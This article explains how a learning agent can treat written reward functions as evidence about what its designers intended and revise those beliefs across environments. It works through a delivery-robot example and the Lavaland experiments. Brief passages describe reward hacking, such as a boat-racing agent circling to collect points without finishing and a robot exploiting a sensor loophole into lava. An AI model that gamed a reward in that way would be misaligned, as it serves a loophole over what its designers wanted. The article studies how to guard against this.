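# Updating an agent's beliefs about the intended reward as it meets new environments

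## What does it mean for an agent to have beliefs about the reward people intended?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns which behaviour earns the most reward. The reward is a number, and people write the rule that produces it, called a reward function. For example, a reward function might subtract half a point for every minute a delivery takes. The agent usually treats the written rule as the complete definition of its task. It can instead treat the rule as evidence of what its writers wanted, combine it with other evidence such as demonstrations and corrections, and assign a probability to each reward function they might have had in mind. These probabilities are the agent's "beliefs about the intended reward", a term that doesn't imply the agent has a mind. Updating the beliefs means recomputing the probabilities when new evidence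 comes in.

Suppose a company tests a delivery robot on a university campus, with the half-point-per-minute rule as its reward function. The paths are wide, the robot drives straight to the door, and nobody minds. The company then sends the robot into a town centre, where the quickest route runs along a narrow pavement and people have to step into the road to let it pass. The software has no bug. The engineers would have penalised crowding pedestrians if they had thought of it, but nothing on the campus gave them a reason to.

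Pavement robots run into this kind of trouble. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* quotes a councillor in Glendale, California, who watched a "stand-off" between a delivery robot and an elderly person in a town where the sidewalks are not particularly wide. His account leaves open whether the robot's objective was at fault or something else, such as its sensors. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes the same pattern for autonomous cars. Engineers tune a reward function on representative traffic scenes, and then the car behaves in ways they never wanted on an unseen road layout. Written rewards can also fail to account for ordinary things. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined nine published reward functions for driving and found that seven rated a trajectory that ends in a crash above one in which the car stays idle.

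### Environments, features and two kinds of reward

From here on, an "environment" means a decision problem without the reward. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a starting point. An environment together with a reward is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

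To score a trajectory, researchers often measure a few properties of it, which they call features, and give each a weight. With φ for the list of measured features and w for the list of weights, the reward is

reward(trajectory) = w · φ(trajectory) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

This is a linear reward function. He and Dragan also allow a neural network in its place, but the linear form makes the reasoning easy to follow because an unknown reward becomes an unknown list of weights.

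The delivery robot's reward depends on two features, the minutes a trip takes and the number of people who have to step aside. In the town centre, the direct route takes 10 minutes and displaces two people, while a side street takes 12 minutes and displaces no one. The engineers wrote the weights −0.5 and 0, which give the direct route a reward of −5 and the side street −6, so the robot goes direct. The reward they intended has weights −0.5 and −1, which give the direct route −7 and the side street −6, so the side street is better.

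The written function is the proxy reward, and the one that captures what the engineers wanted is the intended reward. People's preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes, so the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates them. Regret is the intended reward that the agent loses by following some other reward function, here −6 minus −7, or 1 point. On campus the regret was zero because no route there displaced anybody, so the second feature was 0 everywhere and its weight could not affect any decision. Where several environments matter, researchers average the regret over them, as Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) do in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*.

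### How a choice becomes evidence

The agent never observes the intended reward. It observes things that people do, and it needs a rule for getting from the one to the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, supplies it:

P(reward | evidence, environment) ∝ P(evidence | reward, environment) × P(reward)

The last factor is the prior, the probability the agent gave to a candidate reward function before seeing the evidence. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability it gives to that candidate afterwards. The factor between them is the observation model, which specifies how likely people would be to produce this evidence if they intended that candidate. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent multiplies the two factors for every candidate and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

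Everything contentious sits in the observation model, because it is a theory of human behaviour. The most common one treats evidence as a choice and assumes that people tend to choose what serves the intended reward, with some mistakes:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward of the choice)

Researchers call this the Boltzmann model, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same form, and they call β the rationality parameter. If a person has two options, one better than the other by 1 point, and β is 1, the probability of choosing the better option is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 3.718, or 0.731. At β = 0 the person picks at random, so the probability is one half. At β = 5 it is 0.993. Because β multiplies the reward, its value is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. A person with β = 1 choosing between options 2 points apart behaves the same as a person with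 β = 2 choosing between options 1 point apart.

This formula, the Boltzmann model, has long been used in psychology and economics to model human choice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) adds a derivation. Suppose we know only that a person chooses options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. The Boltzmann model is then the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes the least beyond what we know, and a wider margin corresponds to a lower β. This makes the model a sensible default for unsystematic errors, but it gives no reason to expect that people's errors are unsystematic.

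Suppose the agent in the town centre is considering two candidate rewards and thinks them equally likely. In the first, people who step aside count for nothing (weight 0), and in the second they count for −1 each. An engineer then picks the side street over the other route. The side street is worse by 1 point under the first candidate, so at β = 1 the engineer would pick it with probability 0.269. Under the second it is better by 1 point, and the probability is 0.731. By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability for the second candidate rises from 0.5 to 0.731. If the engineer had instead compared a 10-minute and a 12-minute route on campus, with nobody in the way of either, the choice would have been equally likely under both candidates and the odds would have stayed even.

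### The original Bayesian formulation

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the reward function that someone's behaviour serves. Early methods returned a single reward function, but Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that a typical problem contains too little information to identify just one. In their example, an expert in a small environment keeps taking an action that leads to three different states with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The expert may be trying to get back to the first state because it has a high reward, but a high reward in the second or third state would explain the behaviour equally well.

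Their alternative starts from a prior over reward functions and a record of what the expert did: in this state, that action. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward (and is not, say, experimenting to learn about the environment) and that the expert's policy stays the same over time. Under the second assumption the recorded actions are independent of each other once the reward is fixed, so their probabilities simply multiply. For a single action they use

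P(action | state, reward) ∝ exp(α × Q*(state, action))

where α has the role of β. Q* is the total reward that the expert can expect from taking this action now and acting optimally ever after, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Immediate reward would not do in its place, because a good action often pays off only later: a driver changes lanes now for the sake of an exit two kilometres on.

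The 2007 paper abbreviates the denominator of this formula to a constant. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) writes it out as a sum over all the actions available to the expert. The full sum is safer to compute with because its value differs between candidate rewards.

The prior expresses general knowledge about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably do not matter, and a prior with peaks at the low and high ends for tasks with a few goal states. They also explain why an agent would infer a reward instead of copying the expert's actions directly. Copied actions may not suit a changed environment, but the agent can use a reward function to compute a new policy for it.

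### Other feedback as choices

Demonstrations are only one kind of feedback. Jeon and colleagues noticed that many other kinds fit the same formula once we specify which options the person chose from and what robot behaviour each option stands for.

| Feedback | Options the person had | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
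| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Emergency stop | Press the button or leave it alone | Halt on the spot, or carry on as planned |
| Written reward | Every reward function the designer could have written | What the robot would do with it in the environment the designer had in mind |

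Comparisons are easy to read as choices because the person sees both options. The method adds more with the emergency stop, where the literal command is only "stop". By treating the command as a choice, the agent learns that the person preferred the robot to stand still for the rest of the run rather than carry on, so it lowers the probability of every reward function that favours carrying on. The last row comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats even a written reward as one more observation of what its designer wanted.

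Using the same formula for every kind of feedback also lets an agent combine its evidence. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the intended reward, the agent can multiply their probabilities, and each kind of feedback can have its own β. Jeon and colleagues used this to study which kind of feedback an agent should request next. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, when the agent knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

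One drawback is that the agent has to guess the full set of options the person was choosing from, except in comparisons, where the set is visible. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. For example, an operator who was looking away did not choose to let the robot carry on, but an agent that assumes the operator could have pressed the stop button will count the silence as approval. Researchers also disagree about which options belong in the set. Larian and colleagues model a correction as a comparison between the old trajectory and the corrected one, and leave out the other pushes the person might have given.

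### Why keep a distribution, and why keep revising it

Inferring a whole distribution over reward functions takes a lot of computation. Bajgar and colleagues note that real-world applications of inverse reinforcement learning, such as route-finding in Google Maps and driving in heavy traffic, generally learn a single reward function instead. They argue for a distribution because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, however much of it the agent sees, and because in practice the agent sees only a limited number of demonstrations.

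A theorem in Ramachandran and Amir's paper shows that the policy that minimises expected loss under the agent's present beliefs is the one that is optimal for the average of the reward functions, each weighted by its probability. A sceptic could therefore argue that the agent can keep only this average and discard the rest of its beliefs. This is correct for a single decision with no further evidence to come and no special aversion to bad outcomes.

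Using only the average reward stops being correct once the agent expects to learn more. Compare a robot that is certain the penalty for each displaced pedestrian is 0.5 points with a robot that gives even odds to 0 and 1. Both have the same average penalty, and both score the two routes through the town centre at −6. If the engineer then picks the side street, the certain robot has nothing to revise, so its routes stay tied. The other robot raises its probability for the higher penalty from 0.5 to 0.731, which raises its average penalty per pedestrian to 0.731, and the side street wins. The average alone doesn't determine how far new evidence should move it, or show where the candidate rewards disagree, which an agent has to know if it is to act cautiously there or ask a question.

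Evidence about the intended reward keeps coming because nobody can test everything beforehand. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that robots outside the factory inevitably meet situations and combinations of tasks that no one could have specified exhaustively in advance. He and Dragan describe how this affects reward design. The designer writes a reward function that works in an initial set of environments, finds an environment where it fails, adds that one to the set and writes a new function. This cycle can continue after the product is in use. Ordinarily, the agent treats each version as the final truth until the next one replaces it. He and Dragan propose that it treat every version as evidence about the intended reward, so that the posterior from the earlier environments becomes the prior for the new one.

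The proposal explicitly assumes that a single intended reward would produce the desired behaviour in every environment, both in development and after deployment. Without this assumption, the campus and the town centre would not be evidence about the same reward.

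## What can be learned from a reward written for one environment?

The delivery robot's campus trial tested the −0.5 for each minute in its written reward, because a reward that ignored minutes would have let the robot dawdle. The trial did not test the reward's other weight, the 0 for displaced pedestrians. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets a robot tell which weights were tested from the written reward and the environment the engineers wrote it for.

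In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where possible. She tests her reward on terrain made of dirt and grass, where it works. The robot then comes to a place with lava, which her reward doesn't penalise because she never thought of it. A robot that takes the reward literally drives into the lava if that is the shortest way. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the same story as a product launch in which the robot goes out to all 50 American states, including Hawaii, which has lava.

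### Working backwards from the proxy

A designer who writes a reward has an intended reward in mind, an environment in which she expects the robot to work, a range of proxy reward functions she could write, and some idea of how the robot would behave under each. She picks a proxy that should make the robot behave well in that environment. In inverse reward design, the robot infers the intended reward from her choice, given the environment, the range of proxies, and how it would behave under each.

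The inference rests on one assumption: a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that the proxy produces behaviour with high intended reward in the training environment. This is the Boltzmann model again, with a whole reward function as the choice:

P(proxy | w, environment) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

Here w is a candidate for the intended weights, and φ̃ is the expected feature count, the average value of each feature over the trajectories the robot would produce in the training environment if it followed the proxy. The count is an average because the designer expects the robot to plan well but not perfectly, so one proxy can lead to several trajectories. The product w · φ̃ is the intended reward this behaviour would earn if w were correct.

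The proxy's weights affect the right-hand side only through the behaviour they produce. If one proxy gives displaced pedestrians a weight of 0 and another gives them −50, but the robot drives the same way around the campus under both, the two proxies provide the same evidence.

To get from this to a posterior, the robot has to turn "proportional to" into an actual probability, which means dividing by a normalising constant:

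P(w | proxy, environment) ∝ [exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have written, each with its own φ̃.

Suppose the campus has a direct path that takes 10 minutes and a loop that takes 12, with nobody in the way on either. The robot considers two possible intended weights for minutes, 0 and −0.5, and two for displaced pedestrians, 0 and −1. All four combinations are equally likely at the start. For simplicity, assume that β is 1 and that the engineers had only two proxies to choose from, one that sends the robot down the direct path and one that sends it round the loop. They chose the first. If minutes have a weight of −0.5, the direct path scores −5 and the loop −6, so the engineers would make this choice with probability 0.731. If minutes have a weight of 0, both paths score 0 and the probability is 0.5. The robot's probability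 that minutes matter therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.594, while its probability that displaced pedestrians matter stays at 0.5 because neither path displaces anyone.

The inference fails without the constant Z(w). In the campus example, the candidates that penalise minutes would get a factor of exp(−5), or 0.0067, while the others would get a factor of 1. The robot would conclude, at odds of about 148 to 1, that minutes don't matter, because a reward that penalises nothing gives everything a high score. Dividing by Z(w) compares the proxy that the designer wrote with the ones she passed over. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to the way people interpret speech. Listeners usually take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so.

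The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what else the designer could have written. If the engineers had 100 proxies to choose from and 90 of them would have sent the robot down the direct path, the probability that minutes matter rises only to 0.516, because almost any choice would have produced that route. Here too, the robot has to guess which options the engineers had. A LessWrong post, *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, classifies the ways this guess can be wrong and describes experiments on them, also in a grid with lava.

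### Why the constant is hard to compute

The sum is short with two proxies, but a designer can write any list of weights. Even with only ten possible values for each weight, four features give 10,000 proxies and 50 features give 10⁵⁰. The robot has to solve a planning problem to find φ̃ for each proxy. Statisticians call a distribution like this "doubly intractable". Common sampling methods don't need the overall constant in Bayes' rule, because it is the same for every candidate, but the robot can't ignore Z(w), which differs between candidates.

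Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In one, they drew a limited number of proxies at random, planned for each, and added up their terms. They found that including a term for the behaviour that the candidate w would itself produce helped. This is probably because that behaviour is about the best available if w is right. Without the term, a candidate could look good merely because the random sample contained nothing better.

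The other approximation sums over trajectories instead of proxies:

Z(w) ≈ (sum over all trajectories of exp(w · φ(trajectory)))^β

This constant comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues developed in 2008 to learn rewards from demonstrations. In effect, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the proxy, then infers the reward as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more skilled the robot assumes the designer to be, the larger β is.

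In the campus example, the trajectory constant gives the same answer as the sum over the two proxies when β is 1, but not when β is 5. At β = 5, the sum over proxies gives a probability of 0.665 that minutes matter. This probability could never exceed two thirds, because even a perfect designer's choice between two proxies can at most double the odds. The trajectory constant gives 0.870, because it treats the one written reward as if it were five demonstrations. A robot that uses this approximation and overestimates its designer can therefore become more confident than a single written reward justifies.

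Later researchers found ways to reduce the computation needed for the sum over proxies. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the designer choose among a handful of reward functions, so the sum has only a few terms. They also computed the behaviour for each proxy once and stored it, because it doesn't depend on the candidate w. Planning is still the bottleneck in complicated environments, though. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that the inference methods of the day couldn't track this kind of uncertainty for truly advanced AI systems.

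### What the posterior leaves open

A feature may have the same value in every trajectory possible in the training environment. For example, the lava feature is always 0 on a map without lava. The feature's weight then adds the same amount to the score of every proxy's behaviour, so it cancels between the numerator and Z(w). The probability of the proxy therefore doesn't depend on that weight, and the posterior over the weight is as wide as the prior. A larger β doesn't help, because the weight couldn't affect even a better designer's choice. The robot's beliefs about the weight can change only if its prior links that weight to others. If the robot assumed from the start that people who dislike grass also dislike lava, evidence about grass would shift its beliefs about lava too.

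A literal robot uses whatever weight the proxy gives lava, while the inferring robot has learned nothing about that weight. As Hadfield-Menell explained to Filan, the unknown terrain could, as far as the robot knows, be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold. The average weight on lava stays where the prior put it, so a robot that plans with its average reward may still drive in. To prevent this, the 2017 experiments combined the inference with worst-case planning, in which the robot picks the route that does best under the least favourable of the rewards it considers plausible.

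Features that always vary together also leave the intended reward uncertain. Suppose two sensors both signal whether a cell is the target, and they agree on every training map. A reward that puts all its weight on one sensor produces the same behaviour as a reward that puts it all on the other, or half on each. The evidence can narrow down the sum of the two weights, but how that sum is divided stays as uncertain as it was in the prior.

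How much a feature matters can remain unknown even when the feature varies in the training environment, if it never changes which behaviour is best. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of a customer who sets up an agent to buy flights. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward counts only the price, and the agent picks a 6-dollar flight. She sees that a nonstop flight for 7 dollars is better, so she adds a penalty for stops and gets that flight. She doesn't notice that her reward leaves out overnight flights, and the next time the agent buys one because it is cheap. Inverse reward design wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent could infer from her reward only that the 7-dollar flight was the best one on offer, not what she thinks of overnight flights.

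### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot moves in four directions towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In four conditions, the researchers compared a literal robot, which maximised the proxy, with robots that inferred a posterior (using either constant) and planned for the worst case. They recorded the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

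| Condition | What the robot measures | Why a literal robot may enter lava |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | The proxy's weight on lava made no difference in training |
| Reward hacking | Indicators for dirt, grass and target from each of two sensors | Lava registers as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, whose typical values depend on the terrain | A reward fitted to the familiar terrains gives lava an arbitrary score |
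| Classifier features | The label "dirt", "grass" or "target", which a classifier assigns from the 50 numbers | The classifier may label lava as the target |

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high written reward through a loophole. The researchers' example is a boat-racing game in which points usually correlate with winning, but an agent finds that it can collect points without finishing by circling in one place. Lavaland reproduces this problem with two sensors whose signals agree in training but disagree over lava.

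For the two conditions with indicators, the researchers drew the proxies at random. For the other two, they imagined a designer who forgot that lava might exist and valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. In the raw-observation condition, they took 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and used regression to fit a linear reward to the 50 numbers.

With indicator features, the robots that inferred the intended reward entered lava less often than the one that took the written reward literally, in both the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions. The pattern was much the same with raw observations, although the robot had no indicator for lava. Many rewards over the 50 numbers fit the training behaviour equally well, and some of them happen to penalise lava. Worst-case planning takes those rewards into account. The paper shows how often the robots entered lava in a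 bar chart, without exact figures.

Classifier features were much harder for every robot. The literal robot did worse because the classifier labels each cell before the reward scores it, and with many cells there was a fair chance that the classifier would label at least one lava cell as the target. The inferring robots had difficulty because their candidate rewards were linear in the 50 raw numbers, but the behaviour they had to explain came from planning over labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. They had to find a linear reward that roughly matched the behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it. Finding the match is considerably easier when the proxy is itself linear in the raw numbers.

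These results show that the method can work in a favorable setting. The researchers measured only whether the robot entered lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. Everything unfamiliar on the test maps was dangerous, which is the situation worst-case planning is designed for. Before the main experiment, the researchers also compared several versions of that planning on the side-effect and reward-hacking features and kept the best one, which probably inflates the results in those two conditions.

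### Known limits, and what later work did about them

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot of this kind avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as readily as unfamiliar bad ones. They expected the remedy would be to let the robot ask the designer further questions, and Mindermann and colleagues built an agent that does this. The agent offers a small set of reward functions, the designer picks the best, and the agent updates its beliefs with the inverse reward design formula before it chooses the next set.

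The agent learns more by asking about behaviour that isn't the best available. A perfect designer who picks the best of ten proxies has only ten possible answers, but if she compares them in pairs, the agent can learn her complete ranking, which is one of 3,628,800. With the flight customer, the agent could offer two rewards that both ignore stops, one leading to the 6-dollar overnight flight and the other to a daytime flight for 8 dollars. She wants neither flight, but she picks the reward that leads to the daytime one, and the agent learns that she minds flying overnight. In a simulated comparison, asking about small, randomly chosen sets of rewards overtook ordinary inverse reward design after about five questions, although the agent learned more from the first question when the sets were larger.

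The original method also assumed linear rewards. If Lavaland had described terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no set of three weights would have captured what Alice wanted. Mindermann and colleagues showed that the written rewards can stay linear while the candidates for the intended reward are more complicated, because the formula depends only on the behaviour each written reward produces. Their agent inferred a quadratic reward, with hundreds of terms for pairs of features, from answers about linear rewards. A version that wrongly assumed a linear intended reward became confident but performed badly on new environments.

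The formula also makes the simplifying assumption that the designer's mistakes are independent, while real designers may well make the same mistake every time. Mindermann and colleagues couldn't test this because they simulated the designer with the same formula, and the same β of 0.5, that the agent used to interpret her. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked 30 online participants to set the weights of a reward with sliders until it produced a given route on each of five grid maps. On 100 new maps, a robot that treated the participant's reward as evidence and planned with the average of the posterior had lower regret than one that simply followed the reward.

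That is encouraging and slightly unexpected. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that planning with the average usually differs little from following the proxy, except when the proxy isn't the most plausible candidate. People who have never designed a reward may often write such proxies. But Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired route, which a real designer has to work out herself, so the study doesn't cover mistakes about what good behaviour looks like.

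The robot also has to know which environment the designer had in mind and how she expected it to behave there. If she tuned the reward by watching the robot in a simulator, that environment is the simulator. If she only imagined the situations in which the robot would work, the robot has to estimate what she imagined. Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan that the model also leaves out how designers choose test environments, which they tend to do in a way that conveys what they think is important. For example, an engineer who puts a narrow pavement full of pedestrians in the simulator has shown that pedestrians matter before setting any reward weights, but the formula doesn't use this information.

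Asking better questions doesn't help an agent learn about a feature that its training environment lacks. The agent that Mindermann and colleagues built can ask a person which of two rewards they prefer, but the person judges the rewards by the behaviour each produces in that one environment. If the environment has no lava, the two behaviours can't differ in how they treat lava. The researchers say that the weight of such a feature can't be inferred, and they planned to try designing environments that include the missing features.

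## How do the beliefs change when a new environment arrives?

The robot can learn about lava once it reaches a map that has some. When the designer writes a reward for that map, the robot receives a second batch of evidence and combines it with the first by using its old posterior as the new prior.

Let w stand for a candidate list of intended weights, M₁, M₂ and so on for the environments in the order the robot meets them, and D₁, D₂ and so on for the batches of evidence they yield. P₀ is the prior, and Pₖ is the robot's belief after k batches. The rule for batch k is

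Pₖ(w) ∝ P(Dₖ | w, Mₖ) × Pₖ₋₁(w)

The factor P(Dₖ | w, Mₖ), called the likelihood, comes from the observation model. Once the robot has updated every candidate, it can in principle discard the batch, because Pₖ contains all the information the batch gave about w. *Streaming Variational Bayes* (2013) applies the same rule to streaming data and notes that the result is exact as long as each posterior is exact.

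An agent has to compute the likelihood for the environment its evidence came from. Suppose the delivery robot arrives in the town centre with its campus reward, which gives displaced pedestrians a weight of 0, and wrongly treats that reward as one written for the town centre. There the reward sends it down the direct route, past two people. Assume that the robot knows each minute subtracts 0.5 points, that equally many proxies lead to each route, and that β is 1. Engineers would choose this behaviour with probability 0.731 if they didn't mind displacing people, and with probability 0.269 if they gave each displaced person a weight of −1. The robot's probability that pedestrians matter would fall from 0.5 to 0.269 because of a weight that nobody had tested. If the robot computes the likelihood for the campus instead, where nobody was in the way, the probability stays at 0.5.

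Demonstrations follow the same rule. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the probabilities of all the actions an expert took across all environments. They calculate each probability with Ramachandran and Amir's formula, which uses Q*, a measure of long-run reward. Q* depends on how the environment works, so turning left can be strong evidence on one map and no evidence on another. This method is computationally demanding, since the robot has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward in every environment.

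### A worked example with grass and lava

For example, a robot might be unsure of the penalties for crossing grass and lava. The penalty for each grass cell is either 0 or 1 point, the penalty for each lava cell is either 0 or 5, and the robot considers all four combinations equally likely. It knows that it loses 1 point for every step, and it assumes that β is 1. Both maps offer a three-step route over dirt. The first also has a two-step shortcut over two grass cells, and the second has a two-step shortcut over one lava cell. On each map, the same number of available proxies leads to each route, so the sum over proxies in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula reduces to a choice between two routes. The designer's proxy sends the robot over the dirt on both maps.

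On the grass map, the dirt route scores −3. If grass is harmless, the shortcut scores −2, and the designer would choose the dirt route, which is worse by 1 point, with probability 0.269. If grass carries a penalty of 1 point per cell, the shortcut scores −4, and she would choose the dirt route with probability 0.731. She chose the dirt route, and the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that grass carries a penalty is now 0.731. The map contains no lava, so the probability that lava carries a penalty is still 0.5.

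On the lava map, the shortcut scores −2 if lava is harmless and −7 if lava carries a 5-point penalty. The designer would choose the dirt route with probability 0.269 if lava is harmless and 0.982 if it isn't. The probability that lava carries a penalty therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.982 / (0.982 + 0.269), or 0.785. The probability for grass stays at 0.731 because this map has no grass.

| Grass penalty, lava penalty | Before any map | After the grass map only | After the lava map only | After both maps |
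|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.107 | 0.058 |
| 0, 5 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.393 | 0.211 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.366 | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| 1, 5 | 0.25 | 0.366 | 0.393 | 0.574 |

A robot that meets the lava map first has different beliefs after the first batch, but it ends up with the same probabilities in the last column. A robot that receives both batches at once also reaches these probabilities, by multiplying each prior probability by both likelihoods and dividing by the sum of the products. For the candidate that penalises both terrains, the product is 0.25 × 0.731 × 0.982 = 0.1795. The four products add up to 0.3127, so the candidate's final probability is 0.1795 / 0.3127 = 0.574.

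The second map is enough to change what the robot does. Suppose the robot plans with the average reward and later finds a shortcut that saves three steps but crosses one lava cell. After the grass map alone, its average lava penalty is 2.5 points, so it takes the shortcut. After both maps, the average penalty is 3.9 points, so it goes around the lava.

The designer's avoidance of lava, which is five times as bad as grass, moves the robot's belief only to 0.785 because the robot assumes she chooses unreliably. At β = 1, she would take the longer route with probability 0.269 even if lava were harmless, so her choice can be at most 3.72 times as likely if lava is penalized as if it is harmless. Even an infinite lava penalty would bring the probability only to 0.788. A robot that assumed β = 5 would reach 0.993 from the same choice.

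### Why the order makes no difference

To see why this works in general, put the rule for the first batch into the rule for the second:

P₂(w) ∝ P(D₂ | w, M₂) × P(D₁ | w, M₁) × P₀(w)

The order of the factors doesn't affect their product, so the robot gets the same P₂ whichever batch comes first. Rescaling doesn't change this, because it divides every candidate's probability by the same number.

A single update on both batches uses their joint probability, P(D₁, D₂ | w, M₁, M₂). By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

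P(D₁ | w, M₁, M₂) × P(D₂ | D₁, w, M₁, M₂)

Now assume the batches are conditionally independent given the reward. Once w is fixed, each batch depends only on its own environment, so knowing D₁ doesn't change the probability of D₂. The expression becomes P(D₁ | w, M₁) × P(D₂ | w, M₂), the same product as before. Repeating the argument gives the same result for any number of batches. *Probabilistic Hash Embeddings for Online Learning of Categorical Features* (2025) contains a proof of this kind for data that arrive one item at a time in an arbitrary order.

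The batches don't have to resemble each other, which matters here because two environments offer different routes and so produce different kinds of evidence. In *Batch learning equals online learning in Bayesian supervised learning*, Lê (2025) proves the equivalence for data that are conditionally independent but not necessarily identically distributed, without some of the technical conditions in earlier theorems. Lê traces the idea to Abraham Wald's work on sequential analysis in the 1940s and to the Kalman filter of about 1960, which estimates the state of a moving system by using each posterior as the next prior.

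The order in which a robot meets the maps affects its intermediate beliefs but not its final ones. For example, a third map could have a three-step dirt route and a two-step shortcut that crosses one grass cell and one lava cell. If the designer chooses dirt again, a robot that meets this map first raises its probability of a grass penalty from 0.5 to only 0.544, because a lava penalty would explain the detour well enough. A robot that meets it last goes from 0.731 to 0.744, and the first robot also reaches 0.744 after all three maps.

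This works only if the robot keeps the probabilities of all four combinations. The third map links the two penalties, so evidence that lava is harmless would make a grass penalty more likely. If the robot met this map first and then stored only one probability for grass and one for lava, its final probability for grass would be 0.764.

### What the rule requires

Conditional independence given the reward is a weaker assumption than independence. A designer who avoids grass on one map will probably avoid it on the next, and the robot should expect this, because the same intended reward guides both choices. Conditional independence assumes that the intended reward is the only connection between her choices. It fails if she copies her old weights without checking them, or if one misunderstanding affects everything she writes. If the intended reward changes between environments, the robot needs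 a different update rule.

The likelihood still factorises when the robot chooses its next environment based on what it has learned so far, as in the work of Kleine Buening and colleagues. The robot's choice depends on the intended reward only through the evidence it already has. The choice therefore multiplies every candidate's probability by the same factor, which cancels when the robot rescales the probabilities. If the designer chooses the environment, the factor may not cancel, because her choice may itself be evidence about the intended reward.

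The list of candidate rewards also has to stay the same, but in practice engineers often add features as they go. He and Dragan allow for this, but their agent then has to recompute the posterior from every proxy it has received, with the new weight included, because the old posterior doesn't record how the new feature varied in the old environments. If the feature had the same value on every route through those environments, as lava does on maps without lava, the agent can keep the old posterior and add the new weight with any prior.

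The order of the updates doesn't matter when the robot calculates the posterior exactly. If there are too many candidate rewards to list, the robot has to approximate the posterior, for example by particle filtering, which represents it with a limited sample of candidates. Errors from one update then carry over into the next, so the order can matter.

### Writing a separate reward for each environment

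The product rule suggests a different way to design rewards. Engineers normally look for one reward function that works in all their test environments. Ratner and colleagues describe how frustrating this can be, since a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. In their alternative, independent reward design, the engineer writes a separate reward for each environment and leaves it to the robot to find a common reward behind them:

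P(w | all proxies, all environments) ∝ P(proxy₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(proxyₙ | w, Mₙ) × P₀(w)

Each likelihood is the one from inverse reward design, so the proxies can differ. One might give grass a weight of −1 and another −40, but a single w can account for both as long as each proxy produces good behaviour in its own environment.

Ratner and colleagues compared independent design with joint design, in which the person sets one list of weights for all the environments. In their grid study, each of the 30 participants did both tasks on the same five maps, none of which contained every type of terrain. Independent design took less time and led to lower regret on new maps, and its mean rating for ease of use was 5.49, against 2.35 for joint design. Everyone did the independent task first, so any benefit from practice should have favored joint design.

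The second study had 60 online participants, who set four weights for a simulated robot arm with seven joints, one each for the distance from the end of the arm to a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. A pilot had shown strong practice effects, so this time the researchers varied the order of the tasks. The results were in the same direction as the first study's. Across the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time on average than joint design and produced 69.8% less regret in environments the participants hadn't seen.

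Part of this gain could come from Bayesian inference rather than from dividing up the work, because the robot has to infer a common reward from separate ones but can simply follow a single reward. Ratner and colleagues therefore added a comparison in which the robot also treated the joint reward as evidence. They multiplied its likelihoods over all the environments, as if the participant had chosen the same proxy in each. This reduced the regret of joint design, but independent design was still significantly better in both studies.

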